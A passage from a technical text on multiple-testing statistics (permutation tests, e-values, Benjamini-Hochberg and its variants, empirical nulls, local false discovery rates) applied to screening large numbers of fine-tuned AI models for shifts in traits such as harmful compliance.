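The p-value of 0.0012 for the paired data relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor for the very small p-values that large screens need. A permutation test avoids it. If the derivative and its base behave identically, swapping their two answers to any prompt changes nothing that matters. The screener swaps the answers at random, prompt by prompt, recomputes the difference, and repeats this B times. If b of the B shuffled datasets show a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

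p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula and sets out its conditions, including that the data are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. With clustered prompts, the screener therefore has to swap whole clusters. The simple version tests only for exact equality. It does not work for a null hypothesis that allows an increase of up to 3 points, because the two models are then no longer interchangeable.

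The smallest p-value that B permutations can give is 1/(B + 1). The Bonferroni cutoff for 100,000 hypotheses is 5 in 10 million, so a test needs about two million permutations to reach it. With 1,000 permutations, the p-value can't fall below about 0.001, however large the shift.

Many programs omit the added 1 and report b/B, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and these pass every correction at every cutoff because multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero. In the running example, about 99 unshifted hypotheses would get a p-value of zero. Including the added 1 prevents this and requires no extra permutations.

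Paired yes-or-no answers don't need shuffling. If nothing has shifted, the 36 prompts on which the models disagreed should split like 36 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 27 or more going the derivative's way is then 0.0020, so the normal approximation was too low by about 40%. A test with k disagreements cannot have a p-value below 1 in 2ᵏ, so passing the Bonferroni cutoff takes at least 21 disagreements, and exactly 21 are enough only if they all go in the same direction.

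### E-values

An *e-value* is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. The easiest way to build one is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the same 36 disagreements. Before seeing each result, the gambler stakes half of the current money on the derivative being the model that complied. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the model has not shifted, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected amount stays at one dollar.

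After 27 wins and 9 losses, the gambler has 1.5²⁷ × 0.5⁹, or about 111 dollars, so the e-value is 111. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ending with at least 111 times the starting money is at most 1 in 111, or 0.9%. The exact p-value was 0.2%, so for a single planned test, the e-value gives weaker evidence.

The gambler was also lucky to stake half, which is the best fraction for these data. A stake of one quarter would have ended with 31 dollars. A screener has to fix the stake in advance or base it only on earlier results. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) splits the starting money equally among five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. Together, the five would also finish with about 31 dollars on these data.

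By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars in an unlimited series of fair bets is at most 1 in 20. The screener can therefore check after every prompt, stop when the evidence is strong enough, or abandon a model that looks unshifted and use the prompts on other models. Ordinary tests lose their guarantee when used this way. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard z-test with a 5% cutoff after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six equally good models, conventional rankings checked 200 times produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51% of runs.

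E-values are also easy to combine when the data are related. The average of several e-values is an e-value, however they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If three overlapping sets of prompts give e-values of 30, 2 and 1, the combined e-value is 11. An average of p-values, by contrast, is not always a valid p-value. The same property of e-values lets e-BH, the e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, control the FDR for related tests.

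Dependence within a single series of bets can still be a problem. If two prompts are near-duplicates, the second bet is no longer fair once the first result is known. Gao and colleagues therefore group dependent items, such as the turns of one conversation, into a block and treat the block as a single bet.

They used the method to rank ten openly available models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, dialogue and tool use. They counted one model as better than another only when the evidence was strong enough to control the FWER over all pairs and all runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two runs were enough to settle 41 of the 45 pairs. When they required a margin of one percentage point, the top model no longer counted as better than the second, because it led by only 0.7 points.

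As a check that any screener could copy, they also split 20 runs of the same model into two groups of ten and compared the groups as though they were different models, so any reported difference was false. A competing e-value method, which treats the questions as independent draws, reported more false differences than theirs. The study measured ability rather than safety traits, but their method applies directly to compliance rates, which are also averages of scores between 0 and 1.

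### Errors that many tests share

Tests that are valid individually can still mislead when thousands are run together. As the first calculations showed, noise in the measurement of a base model raises or lowers the false-flag rate across all its derivatives at once. If the base and its derivatives each give 538 answers, the comparisons of any two derivatives with the base have a correlation of about 0.5.

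Collecting more answers from the base reduces the correlation between its derivatives' comparisons, and it takes little extra computation per comparison because hundreds of derivatives share those answers. If most of the noise comes from the randomness of individual answers, collecting ten base answers per prompt cuts the correlation to 0.09 and shrinks the standard error of every comparison by about 26%. The extra answers don't remove peculiarities in how the base responds to these prompts, which still affect all of its derivatives' comparisons.

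A new version of the judge can affect the whole screen. Suppose the screener scored the references in January with one version, then scores 5,000 models in June with a version that rates compliance 3 points higher. At a 5% cutoff, about 46% of the unshifted models, or roughly 2,300, would be flagged for compliance.

Judges do change by amounts that matter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judges on Brazilian exam essays. All five changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each.

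Subtracting the average change would correct the scores of a judge that has only become more lenient. If the judge now ranks the answers differently, subtraction would not help, so Zhang and Yang recommend scoring everything again. If it has stopped distinguishing good answers from bad, they see no remedy except to stop using it. They suggest about 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of examples to find out which of these has happened. Sunkavalli's smaller check used 20 fixed essays and caught four of the five changes. Catching the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

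In Li's version of the check, people label a fixed set of answers once. The current judge rescores those answers repeatedly, and an e-value tracks the accumulated evidence that the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. Because the answers and labels stay fixed, any change in the gap must come from the judge. The method detected a real change of judge in 60 of 60 runs.

All three studies used judges of writing quality or helpfulness, so the changes may be larger or smaller for judges of harmful compliance. A screener can avoid most of the problem by saving every answer and having one version of the judge score the model and its reference together.

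### Overdispersion and the empirical null

Even after these precautions, some errors will remain that the standard errors don't include. They become visible when the screener plots thousands of results together. For each hypothesis, the screener computes a z-score, which is the observed difference (less any margin) divided by its standard error. With no margin and no real differences, the z-scores should form a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their spread is wider, statisticians call them *overdispersed*.

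Suppose the standard deviation is 1.3 and the screener flags every z-score above 3.64, roughly the cutoff the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would choose in the running example for an FDR of 10%. If the standard deviation were 1, as the theory assumes, about 14 of the 99,000 unshifted hypotheses would exceed the cutoff. At 1.3, the cutoff is only 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and about 253 exceed it. If the real shifts are spread out in the same way, about 190 of them exceed it too, so 57% of the flags are false instead of the expected 10%.

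The 1.3 is an assumption, but values from other fields make it plausible. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) shows a set of gene measurements with a fitted standard deviation of 1.33. Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) gives 1.52 for a comparison of 3,748 Californian high schools.

Efron lists several causes that have close counterparts among AI models. The mathematical assumptions behind the test may fail. Measurements that should be independent may be correlated, as those from similar prompts are. Cases may differ in unrecorded ways, which for models could include the prompt template or the length of the answers. Permutation tests do not detect these differences, because shuffling leaves them out.

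Correlation between the hypotheses can change the overall spread of the z-scores even when each test is valid. Efron repeatedly simulated 3,000 correlated z-scores and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The false share of discoveries averaged 9% across all runs, which is within the target, but it averaged 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest spread and 29% in the 5% with the widest. A screener runs only one sweep, but can tell from the spread of its z-scores whether its false share is probably well above the target.

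Efron replaces the theoretical curve with an *empirical null*, the distribution of test statistics among unshifted cases as estimated from the data. He fits a normal curve to the central part of the histogram, assuming that most z-scores near zero come from unshifted cases and that at least 90% of all cases are unshifted. If the fitted curve has mean m and standard deviation s, each z-score becomes (z − m)/s, and the p-value is calculated from this adjusted score.

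The choice between a theoretical and an empirical null can determine a study's result. In a comparison of two types of hereditary breast cancer, the theoretical null identified 107 genes at an FDR of 10%, and the empirical null identified none. In an HIV study, the z-scores were less spread out than theory predicts, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of genes identified from 22 to 180.

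The main objection is that a fitted null can absorb real shifts if they are widespread. Suppose a popular training dataset raises compliance by 2 points in most derivatives of a base model. The centre of the histogram moves up by about one standard error, the fitted curve moves with it, and the derivatives all look normal. Real shifts of varying size would also widen the curve, making each one harder to detect. Efron acknowledges that the z-scores alone cannot show whether this has happened, because the data fit equally well if some of the real shifts are counted as part of the null. His assumption that at least 90% of cases are null is reasonable for genes, but a screener cannot be sure it holds for a family of fine-tuned models.

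The screener can answer much of this objection by estimating the null from models that are known not to have changed. It measures the same model twice, on different days and with fresh answers, and computes a z-score for the difference. If the weights and settings stayed the same, these z-scores cannot contain real shifts. Repeating 2,000 of the 100,000 measurements would add about 2% to the number of measurements and estimate a standard deviation of 1.3 to within about 0.02. With only 200 repeats, the uncertainty is about 0.065, and the predicted number of false flags could be anywhere from 160 to 380.

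*Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) illustrates the value of such known cases. It compares several ways of estimating the null distribution, two of which led to 102 and 240 discoveries from the same protein data. Only the methods that used negative controls, proteins expected to show no effect, gave p-values that behaved roughly as they should.

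Repeat tests of an unchanged model miss the errors of a judge that reacts to a new style, because the model's style is the same both times. They therefore tend to make the null too narrow, while a curve fitted to the whole screen may make it too wide. Suppose the repeats have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1, while the fitted curve has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The derivatives then comply about 0.7 points more than their references on average, and their differences vary by about 1.3 points beyond the measurement noise. Both figures are well below a 3-point margin. A sensible compromise is to take the null's centre from the repeats, so that a general drift stays visible, and its spread from the fitted curve.

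A wider null distribution makes real shifts harder to find. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the screener has to raise the cutoff from 3.64 to 4.73 to get back to 14 false flags, and the number of real shifts caught falls from about 190 to about 40. If more varied prompts and a single judge version brought the standard deviation down to 1.1, a cutoff of 4.00 would be enough, and the screen would catch about 84 real shifts.

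## Controlling the false discovery rate in one sweep

Once every hypothesis on the screening list has a valid p-value, the screener needs a cutoff. The Bonferroni correction sets it in advance, at 5% divided by the number of hypotheses. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) calculates it from the p-values, so the cutoff loosens when many of them are small. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced BH and proposed the FDR as the error rate to control.

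### BH on ten p-values

Suppose a screener tests one model on ten traits and accepts an FDR of 10%. The steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank a limit, equal to the rank × 10% / 10. The smallest p-value has a limit of 0.01, the next 0.02, and so on.
3. Find the last rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that hypothesis and every one ranked before it.

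| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | no |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so BH flags the first three traits. That includes the second, even though its p-value exceeds its limit. An uncorrected 5% cutoff would flag four traits, and Bonferroni, with a cutoff of 0.005, would flag one.

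The limits come from a rough estimate of the share of flags that are false. If none of the ten traits had shifted, a cutoff of 0.046 would produce 10 × 0.046 = 0.46 false flags on average. That cutoff flags four traits here, so the estimated false share is 0.46/4, or 11.5%, which is too high. A cutoff of 0.028 flags three, so the estimate is 0.28/3, or 9.3%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure always picks the cutoff that gives the most flags while keeping this estimate within the target.

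An estimate of this kind could mislead, because the screener chooses the cutoff after looking at the data. The proof that it doesn't, for independent tests, is short. This version follows Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*. Let m be the number of hypotheses and q the target. Take one unshifted hypothesis, hold all the other p-values fixed, and let k be the number of flags there would be if this hypothesis were among them. It joins them only if its own p-value is at most kq/m, which happens with probability kq/m. If it does, it is one false flag among k and adds 1/k to the false share. Its expected contribution is therefore

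(kq/m) × (1/k) = q/m,

whatever k happens to be. A larger k makes a false flag more likely but makes it count for less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Adding up all m₀ unshifted hypotheses gives an FDR of q × m₀/m. In the running example this is 10% × 99,000/100,000, or 9.9%.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried the procedure on a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The doctors had compared 15 cardiac and other outcomes without correction and reported lower mortality under the new treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni at 5% has a cutoff of 0.0033, which leaves three significant outcomes and excludes the mortality result. BH at 5% keeps four, including mortality, which has the fourth-smallest p-value and therefore a limit of 4/15 of 5%, or 0.013.

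### The running example, corrected

In the running example, 1,000 of the 100,000 hypotheses are real shifts. With 538 prompts per side, BH at 10% settles on a p-value cutoff of about 0.00014, or 3.64 standard errors. The results, averaged over many sweeps with independent tests, are:

| Prompts per side | Rule | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538 | 5% cutoff, no correction | 800 | 4,950 |
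| 538 | BH at 10% | 125 | 14 |
| 538 | Bonferroni at 5% | 8 | 0.05 |
| 2,150 | BH at 10% | 970 | 107 |
| 2,150 | Bonferroni at 5% | 530 | 0.05 |

BH cuts the share of false positives in the list from 86% to 10% and finds about 15 times as many real shifts as Bonferroni, but it still misses 875 of the 1,000 real shifts. No correction can avoid this, because 538 prompts are too few to separate a five-point shift from the noise across 99,000 unshifted hypotheses.

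Using four times as many prompts, about 2,150 per side, raises the number of true flags to about 970. False flags also rise, from 14 to 107, because BH holds their share constant and the list is now almost eight times as long. This takes 215 million answers from the models alone, instead of 53.8 million. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,370 prompts under BH, or 2,860 under Bonferroni.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated a similar increase in required sample size for public rankings of AI models. Five small models answered four standard tests, and comparing every pair of models on each test gave 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11, which raised the number of comparisons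 with too few questions to 14.

In the running example, the corresponding multiplier is about 5.3. The screen makes 2,500 times as many comparisons as Kotawala's, but its multiplier is only about two and a half times as large. This is because the tail of the normal curve thins out so quickly that a slightly higher cutoff excludes many more false flags. The number of prompts needed therefore depends more on the size of the shift than on the number of comparisons, since halving the shift roughly quadruples the prompts.

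BH barely changed Kotawala's rankings. Every significant gap above five points stayed significant after the correction, because those p-values were already practically zero. Someone looking for rare and modest shifts can't expect BH to remove so few results.

### How bad a single sweep can be

An FDR of 10% is an average over many sweeps, but the screener has only one. Benjamini and Hochberg explain why no procedure can guarantee more than this about the false share of a particular list. If no model has shifted, every flag is false, so even one flag makes that share 100%. In that case, BH at 10% returns an empty list in about nine sweeps out of ten and an entirely false list in the tenth.

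With 139 flags and independent tests, the share of false flags would stay between roughly 5% and 15% in most sweeps. Shared noise makes that share much less stable. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 two-sided tests, a tenth of them with real effects, with BH applied at 10%. When the tests were independent, the false share averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of about one point. When the typical correlation between tests was 0.1, the average was still 9%, but the standard deviation rose to about five points.

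Sun also gives an exact formula for the false share of any one list:

false share = q × (m₀/m) × (false flags that occurred / false flags expected at that cutoff).

If shared noise pushes three times as many unshifted models past the cutoff as theory predicts, about 30% of the flags in that sweep will be false, instead of the targeted 10%. Other sweeps have unusually few false flags, so the average across sweeps barely changes.

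Sun's theory covers weak correlation and screens that flag a sizeable fraction of their hypotheses, but the running example flags only about one in 700. The swings in Sun's formula grow as the cutoff gets stricter, so a sparse screen is probably less stable than the simulated one. The spread of the z-scores gives some warning of these swings, as it did in Efron's simulations. Sun used the estimated noise distribution to estimate what share of the flags in each data set were false, and across 1,000 realistic data sets the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares.

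Because the false discovery rate is an average over all flags, obvious true flags can also hide a high error rate among the rest. Suppose the screener includes 1,000 openly uncensored models after all. All of them are flagged, so BH loosens its cutoff for everything else. Among the original 100,000 hypotheses, true flags rise from 125 to about 310 and false ones from 14 to about 140. The full list of flags is still 10% false, as intended, but 31% of the flags among the original hypotheses, the only ones that give the screener new information, are false. This is the strongest reason to leave such models out.

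### Tests that share a reference

The short proof assumed independent tests, and comparisons within a model family are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still controls the FDR under a condition called positive regression dependence. Under this condition, a higher test statistic for a comparison with no true shift never makes high values of the other statistics less likely.

The most common comparison in model screening tests many derivatives for an increase over one shared base. It meets this condition because an error in the base's measured rate pushes every result in the same direction. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that BH is valid for one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics in the equivalent medical problem, where many treatments are compared with a single control group. In one of their examples, which compared six groups of mice with one control group,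 BH at 5% flagged four groups, while a method that controls the FWER had flagged three.

BH is less certain to control the false discovery rate when the screener compares each model with its immediate parent. If chance makes a model's measured compliance too high, the model looks worse than its parent and its own child looks better by comparison, so the two comparisons are negatively correlated. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) points out that one-sided normal tests can push BH's false discovery rate above its target only if some of the tests are negatively dependent. Comparing every model with the root of its family avoids this source of negative dependence.

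Two-sided tests are harder to analyse because a shared error can push one test statistic towards the upper cutoff and another towards the lower one. For about twenty years, simulations led statisticians to believe that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests with any correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro disproved this in July 2026 after about 90 minutes of reasoning. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are null, and a single shared source of noise moves their test statistics in the opposite direction from the real effects. With a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%. Sun puts the exact limit for very many tests at about 1.16%.

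An excess of that size would not matter to a screener. Worse cases exist, but *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves an upper bound on the false discovery rate of order q log(1/q) for normal test statistics, so the rate does not keep growing with the number of hypotheses.

For p-values with completely unknown dependence there is the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which runs BH with q divided by

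1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 100,000 hypotheses the sum is about 12.1, so a target of 10% becomes 0.83%. In the running example this leaves about 11 true flags, only slightly more than the 8 that Bonferroni finds. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the kind of dependence that produces the worst case as bizarre and rare in practice. For one-sided comparisons with a root model, the correction loses too many true flags for the protection it adds, and ordinary BH is the better default.

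### E-BH

A screener who wants a guarantee under any dependence among the tests can replace p-values with e-values. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduces the e-BH procedure, which sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and flags the top k. With 100,000 hypotheses and a 10% target, a single flag needs an e-value of at least one million, and a list of 139 flags needs e-values of at least about 7,200 each.

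The proof bounds the false share, which is the fraction of flags that are false. If the list has R flags, every flagged e-value is at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false share, so the false share is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all m₀ unshifted hypotheses. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most one, so the FDR, which is the expected false share, is at most q × m₀/m. The bound holds even if the e-values are correlated, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values under any dependence, which is also why an average of dependent e-values is still an e-value.

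Small measurement errors also raise the bound on the false discovery rate only slightly. If they raise the average e-value of unshifted models from 1 to 1.2, the bound rises from 10% to 12%. Wang and Ramdas know of no equally simple result for BH.

The drawback of e-BH is lower power. Suppose the screener in the running example builds each e-value as a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a five-point increase explains the data than no increase does. With 538 prompts per side, e-BH would almost never flag anything. With 2,150, it would find about 860 real shifts and 5 false ones, compared with 970 real and 107 false for BH. About 0.5% of e-BH's flags would then be false, one-twentieth of the target. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this gap as typical and looks for ways to recover the lost power. According to *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025),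 newer "closed" versions of e-BH and of the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction dominate the originals, so a screener loses nothing by switching.

Giving up 110 true flags for a list with almost no false ones looks attractive at 2,150 prompts, particularly if negative correlations are a concern, but at 538 prompts there are no true flags to give up.

### Estimating how many hypotheses are null

Run at level q, BH has a false discovery rate of q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of unshifted hypotheses among the m tested, so it is stricter than necessary when many hypotheses are real shifts. In 2002 the statistician John Storey proposed estimating the unshifted share, m₀/m, and loosening the threshold to match. P-values of unshifted hypotheses spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real shifts cluster near 0, so nearly all p-values above 0.5 come from unshifted hypotheses. Doubling the number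 of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of m₀. The adaptive procedure then runs BH at q divided by the estimated share.

If half of all hypotheses were real shifts, a screener could run BH at 20% and still have an FDR of 10%. In the running example, the estimated share of hypotheses with no real shift would be about 99%, so the screener could raise the BH level only from 10% to 10.1%.

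The adaptive version can also set the cutoff badly. If the base model's answers happen to be low, all its derivatives get smaller p-values, fewer of which exceed 0.5, and the adaptive version loosens its cutoff just when false flags are most common. Adding a margin makes the cutoff too strict instead. With a three-point margin and 538 prompts, about 95% of unshifted models have p-values above 0.5, so the estimated unshifted share is 190%, which would nearly halve the target. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, objects more generally that adaptive versions gain when real effects are plentiful, lose when they are rare, and have not been proven to control the false discovery rate under positive dependence.

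Goeman's own alternative, closed BH, never flags fewer hypotheses than BH and is valid under the same positive dependence. On one data set of 4,919 hypotheses, it raised the number of discoveries at a 10% FDR from 1,728 to 1,856. It also gains most when many null hypotheses are false, so it would probably add little to a screen for rare shifts.

### The chance that one flag is false

A developer whose model is on the list will want to know about that model, and an FDR of 10% doesn't answer the question. The local false discovery rate does. It is the probability that a hypothesis with a particular z-score is unshifted:

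local FDR(z) = π₀f₀(z) / [π₀f₀(z) + π₁f₁(z)].

Here π₀ and π₁ are the shares of unshifted and shifted hypotheses, and f₀ and f₁ are the heights of their z-score curves at z. In the running example, π₀ is 0.99 and the curves are normal, centred at 0 and 2.49.

A flag that barely passes the BH cutoff, a z-score of 3.64, has a 20% chance of being false. That chance falls to 3% at a z-score of 4.5 and below 1% at 5. The average across the list is 10% because the strong flags offset the weak ones. A screener who publishes the list should therefore report each entry's local FDR, or at least its z-score, rather than apply the 10% average to every model.

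The same formula applies to the earlier pair of models, which complied 54 and 72 times, for an unpaired z-score of 1.71. If that pair came from this screen, there would be a 97% chance that the derivative had not shifted, despite the p-value of 0.044.

Nobody knows π₁ or f₁, so Efron, whose empirical null supplies f₀, estimates the whole denominator from the histogram of all z-scores. This works well in the middle, where there are thousands of scores, but less well in the tail, where the flagged models are. Local FDRs from a real screen are therefore rough, and reporting them to even one decimal place overstates their precision.

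### Weights for dangerous traits and popular models

BH treats a shift in flattery and a shift in willingness to help with weapons as equally important. Weighted BH lets the screener prioritize some shifts by giving each hypothesis a weight, with an average of 1 over the whole list, and dividing each p-value by its weight before running BH. In e-BH, the screener multiplies each e-value by its weight instead. Wang and Ramdas show that e-BH keeps its guarantee under any dependence among the e-values, with any weights chosen before the results are in.

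Suppose one trait in the running example gets a weight of 5, which leaves 0.79 for each of the other 19. If each trait has 50 real shifts, true flags on the favoured trait rise from about 6 to about 12, and the other traits together lose 13 of their 119. The screener loses a few true flags overall but finds more on the trait they care about most.

The extra flags are also less reliable. About three of the 15 or so flags on the favoured trait are false (22%), compared with 9% of the flags on other traits. The 10% target applies to the combined list, and weighting puts more of the permitted errors on the trait where a public accusation would do the most harm. Flags on a heavily weighted trait therefore need retesting more than the others do.

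Weights can also depend on usage, so that a shift in a model with a million downloads is more likely to be detected than one in a model with fifty. Downloads are so unequal that strictly proportional weights would give nearly the whole budget to a few models, so the weights need a cap. A cap between 5 and 10 seems reasonable, though this is a judgement that no study has tested on AI models.

### A training-data audit

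Few examples of BH on language models have been published so far. One of the most careful is the training data audit in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026). The null hypothesis is that a given document was not in the model's training data, and a flag means that it probably was. The share of false flags matters because a rights holder might take the list of flagged documents to court.

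Niu and colleagues score each document by how well the model predicts its text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. They compare each score with the scores of n documents known to be absent from the training data. If b of those n documents score at least as high, the p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1), the same form as a permutation p-value. They then apply BH at 10% to the p-values to choose which documents to list as training data.

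All the p-values depend on the same n comparison documents, so they are correlated. Niu and colleagues prove that BH still controls the FDR if the scores of the comparison documents and the untrained documents under audit are *exchangeable*. This means that swapping these documents would not change the joint distribution of their scores, even given the scores of the documents that were in the training data. If the scores are only approximately exchangeable, the FDR bound rises by at most δ, the largest difference between any event's actual probability and its probability under exact exchangeability.

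They tested the method on collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents, drawing 1,000 collections for each setting. In the main experiments the measured FDR stayed below 10%, but power varied enormously:

- For scientific papers used in the original training of Pythia-6.9B, an openly documented research model, BH found only 11 to 13% of the papers even when every paper in the collection had been in the training data.
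- For synthetic texts used to fine-tune a smaller Pythia model, it found less than a third.
- For medical questions and answers used to fine-tune a small Llama model, it found about 75% when half the collection had been used, and over 90% when the proportion was higher.

The target was the same in all three, so an FDR of 10% does not indicate how much a screen has missed. When half the scientific papers had been in the training data, a test of the whole collection detected that some had been in 75 to 100% of collections, while BH identified fewer than a tenth of those papers.

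The guarantee failed when the data were no longer exchangeable. In the medical experiment, Niu and colleagues included more long answers among the comparison records, and the measured FDR rose above 10% in collections where only a tenth of the records had been used for training. A trait screen could fail in the same way if the models known to be unchanged wrote longer or shorter answers than the derivatives under test.

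Copying the method directly would also require many comparisons with unchanged models. With 2,000 repeat measurements, no p-value can be smaller than 1/2,001. In a list of 100,000 hypotheses, a p-value that large passes BH at 10% only if at least 500 hypotheses have it. In the running example, only about 260 hypotheses would have shifts larger than all 2,000 repeats, so BH would flag nothing. Reaching the cutoff of 0.00014 takes more than 7,000 repeats. Fitting a normal curve to the repeats requires fewer, but it assumes the curve's tail is accurate.

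### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject adjusting for multiple comparisons altogether. In 1990 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that it is unnecessary. In his view, adjusting presumes that chance explains everything until proved otherwise, weakens a finding merely because the researcher also looked at other things, and discards real leads to avoid false ones. He preferred to report every result unadjusted and let later research determine which ones are real.

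The argument appeals to anyone screening for dangerous behaviour, where a missed shift may do far more damage than a false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg agreed that protection against even a single error is often unnecessary, and suspected that the resulting loss of power was why some statisticians still recommended ignoring multiple comparisons. But they also expected researchers to emphasise the significant results, and an uncorrected p-value is misleading when it has been selected for being small.

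A dispute about lead poisoning shows how much the choice of correction can matter. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children with higher and lower levels of lead in their shed teeth on 35 measures of behaviour, intelligence and reaction time. The study influenced American limits on lead exposure, and critics attacked it partly because it corrected for each group of measures separately instead of for all 35 together. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed the published p-values. Controlling the FWER at 5% gave six significant harms with separate corrections but only two with a joint one, which seemed to support the critics. BH at 5% gave nine significant harms whether the corrections were separate or joint.

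Rothman's objection to presuming chance is strongest when a study has a few hypotheses, each plausible in advance. In a screen where 99% of hypotheses are null, chance really is the best explanation for most small p-values, and the uncorrected list is 86% false. What remains of the objection concerns costs, and the local FDR makes it possible to put numbers on them. A flag is worth raising if

(probability of a real shift) × (cost of missing it) > (probability of no shift) × (cost of a false alarm).

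At the BH cutoff in the running example, the weakest flag has a 20% chance of being false. Stopping there makes sense only if a miss is about a quarter as bad as a false alarm. That may be right for a published accusation, but it is surely wrong for a private list of models to retest for help with weapons. An uncorrected 5% cutoff is right when a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm, which could be reasonable for some traits.

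The screener can accept more false flags to miss fewer real shifts, as Rothman prefers, and still correct for multiple comparisons by setting a higher target FDR. Benjamini and Yekutieli suggest that screening studies may use levels above the conventional ones. With BH at 50%, the running example yields about 450 true flags and 440 false ones. Retesting all 890 with 5,000 fresh prompts each takes about 4.5 million answers, 8% of the number used in the sweep. The uncorrected list contains 350 more real shifts, but retesting its 5,750 flags takes about 29 million answers.

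## Testing model families first, then models and traits

In a flat BH list, every flag counts as a separate discovery, but many flags in a model family can come from one event. Suppose a popular fine-tune complies with harmful requests far more often than its root, and 400 models made from it inherit the change. All 400 have shifted relative to the root, so the list gains 400 discoveries from one developer's decision.

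The inherited flags also loosen the cutoff for unrelated models, as openly uncensored models did. Adding 400 near-certain flags to the running example keeps the combined list at 10% false, but more than doubles the false share among flags on unrelated models, to 22%. A screener can recognise uncensored models from their tags and leave them out, but an inherited shift may not be labelled.

Quantized copies and re-uploads add to the problem. Exact re-uploads are easy to remove before testing because their checksums match those of the original files. It is better to keep quantized copies, since compression could change behaviour.

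Removing duplicates after the correction is a mistake because real shifts tend to have more copies than false flags do, so pruning mostly removes true flags. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives a toy example in which dropping redundant discoveries after BH raises the false share from one-sixth to one-third. Merging the 400 inherited flags into one would leave 22% of the list false.

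### False flags by family

Suppose the 5,000 models come from 200 families of 25, and the screener tests them for one trait. In ten families, 20 of the 25 models have inherited an obvious shift. Nothing has shifted in the other 190. BH at 10% on the flat list of 5,000 hypotheses gives, on average:

| | Ten shifted families | 190 unshifted families | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 200 | 0 | 200 |
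| False flags | 0.2 | 21 | 21 |
| Share of flags that are false | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| Families with a flag | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The list meets its 10% target, but two-thirds of the families on it contain no shifted models. BH applies the same p-value cutoff, here about 0.0044, to every model, so each unshifted model is equally likely to be falsely flagged. Nearly all unshifted models are in families with no shifted models, so nearly all false flags are too.

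*Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* reports this pattern in a simulation of 3,000 genetic variants and 100 traits, in which 60 of the variants affected 25 traits each. Applying BH to all 300,000 hypotheses together kept the overall FDR at 5%, but for many of the variants with at least one flag, all or nearly all of the flags were false.

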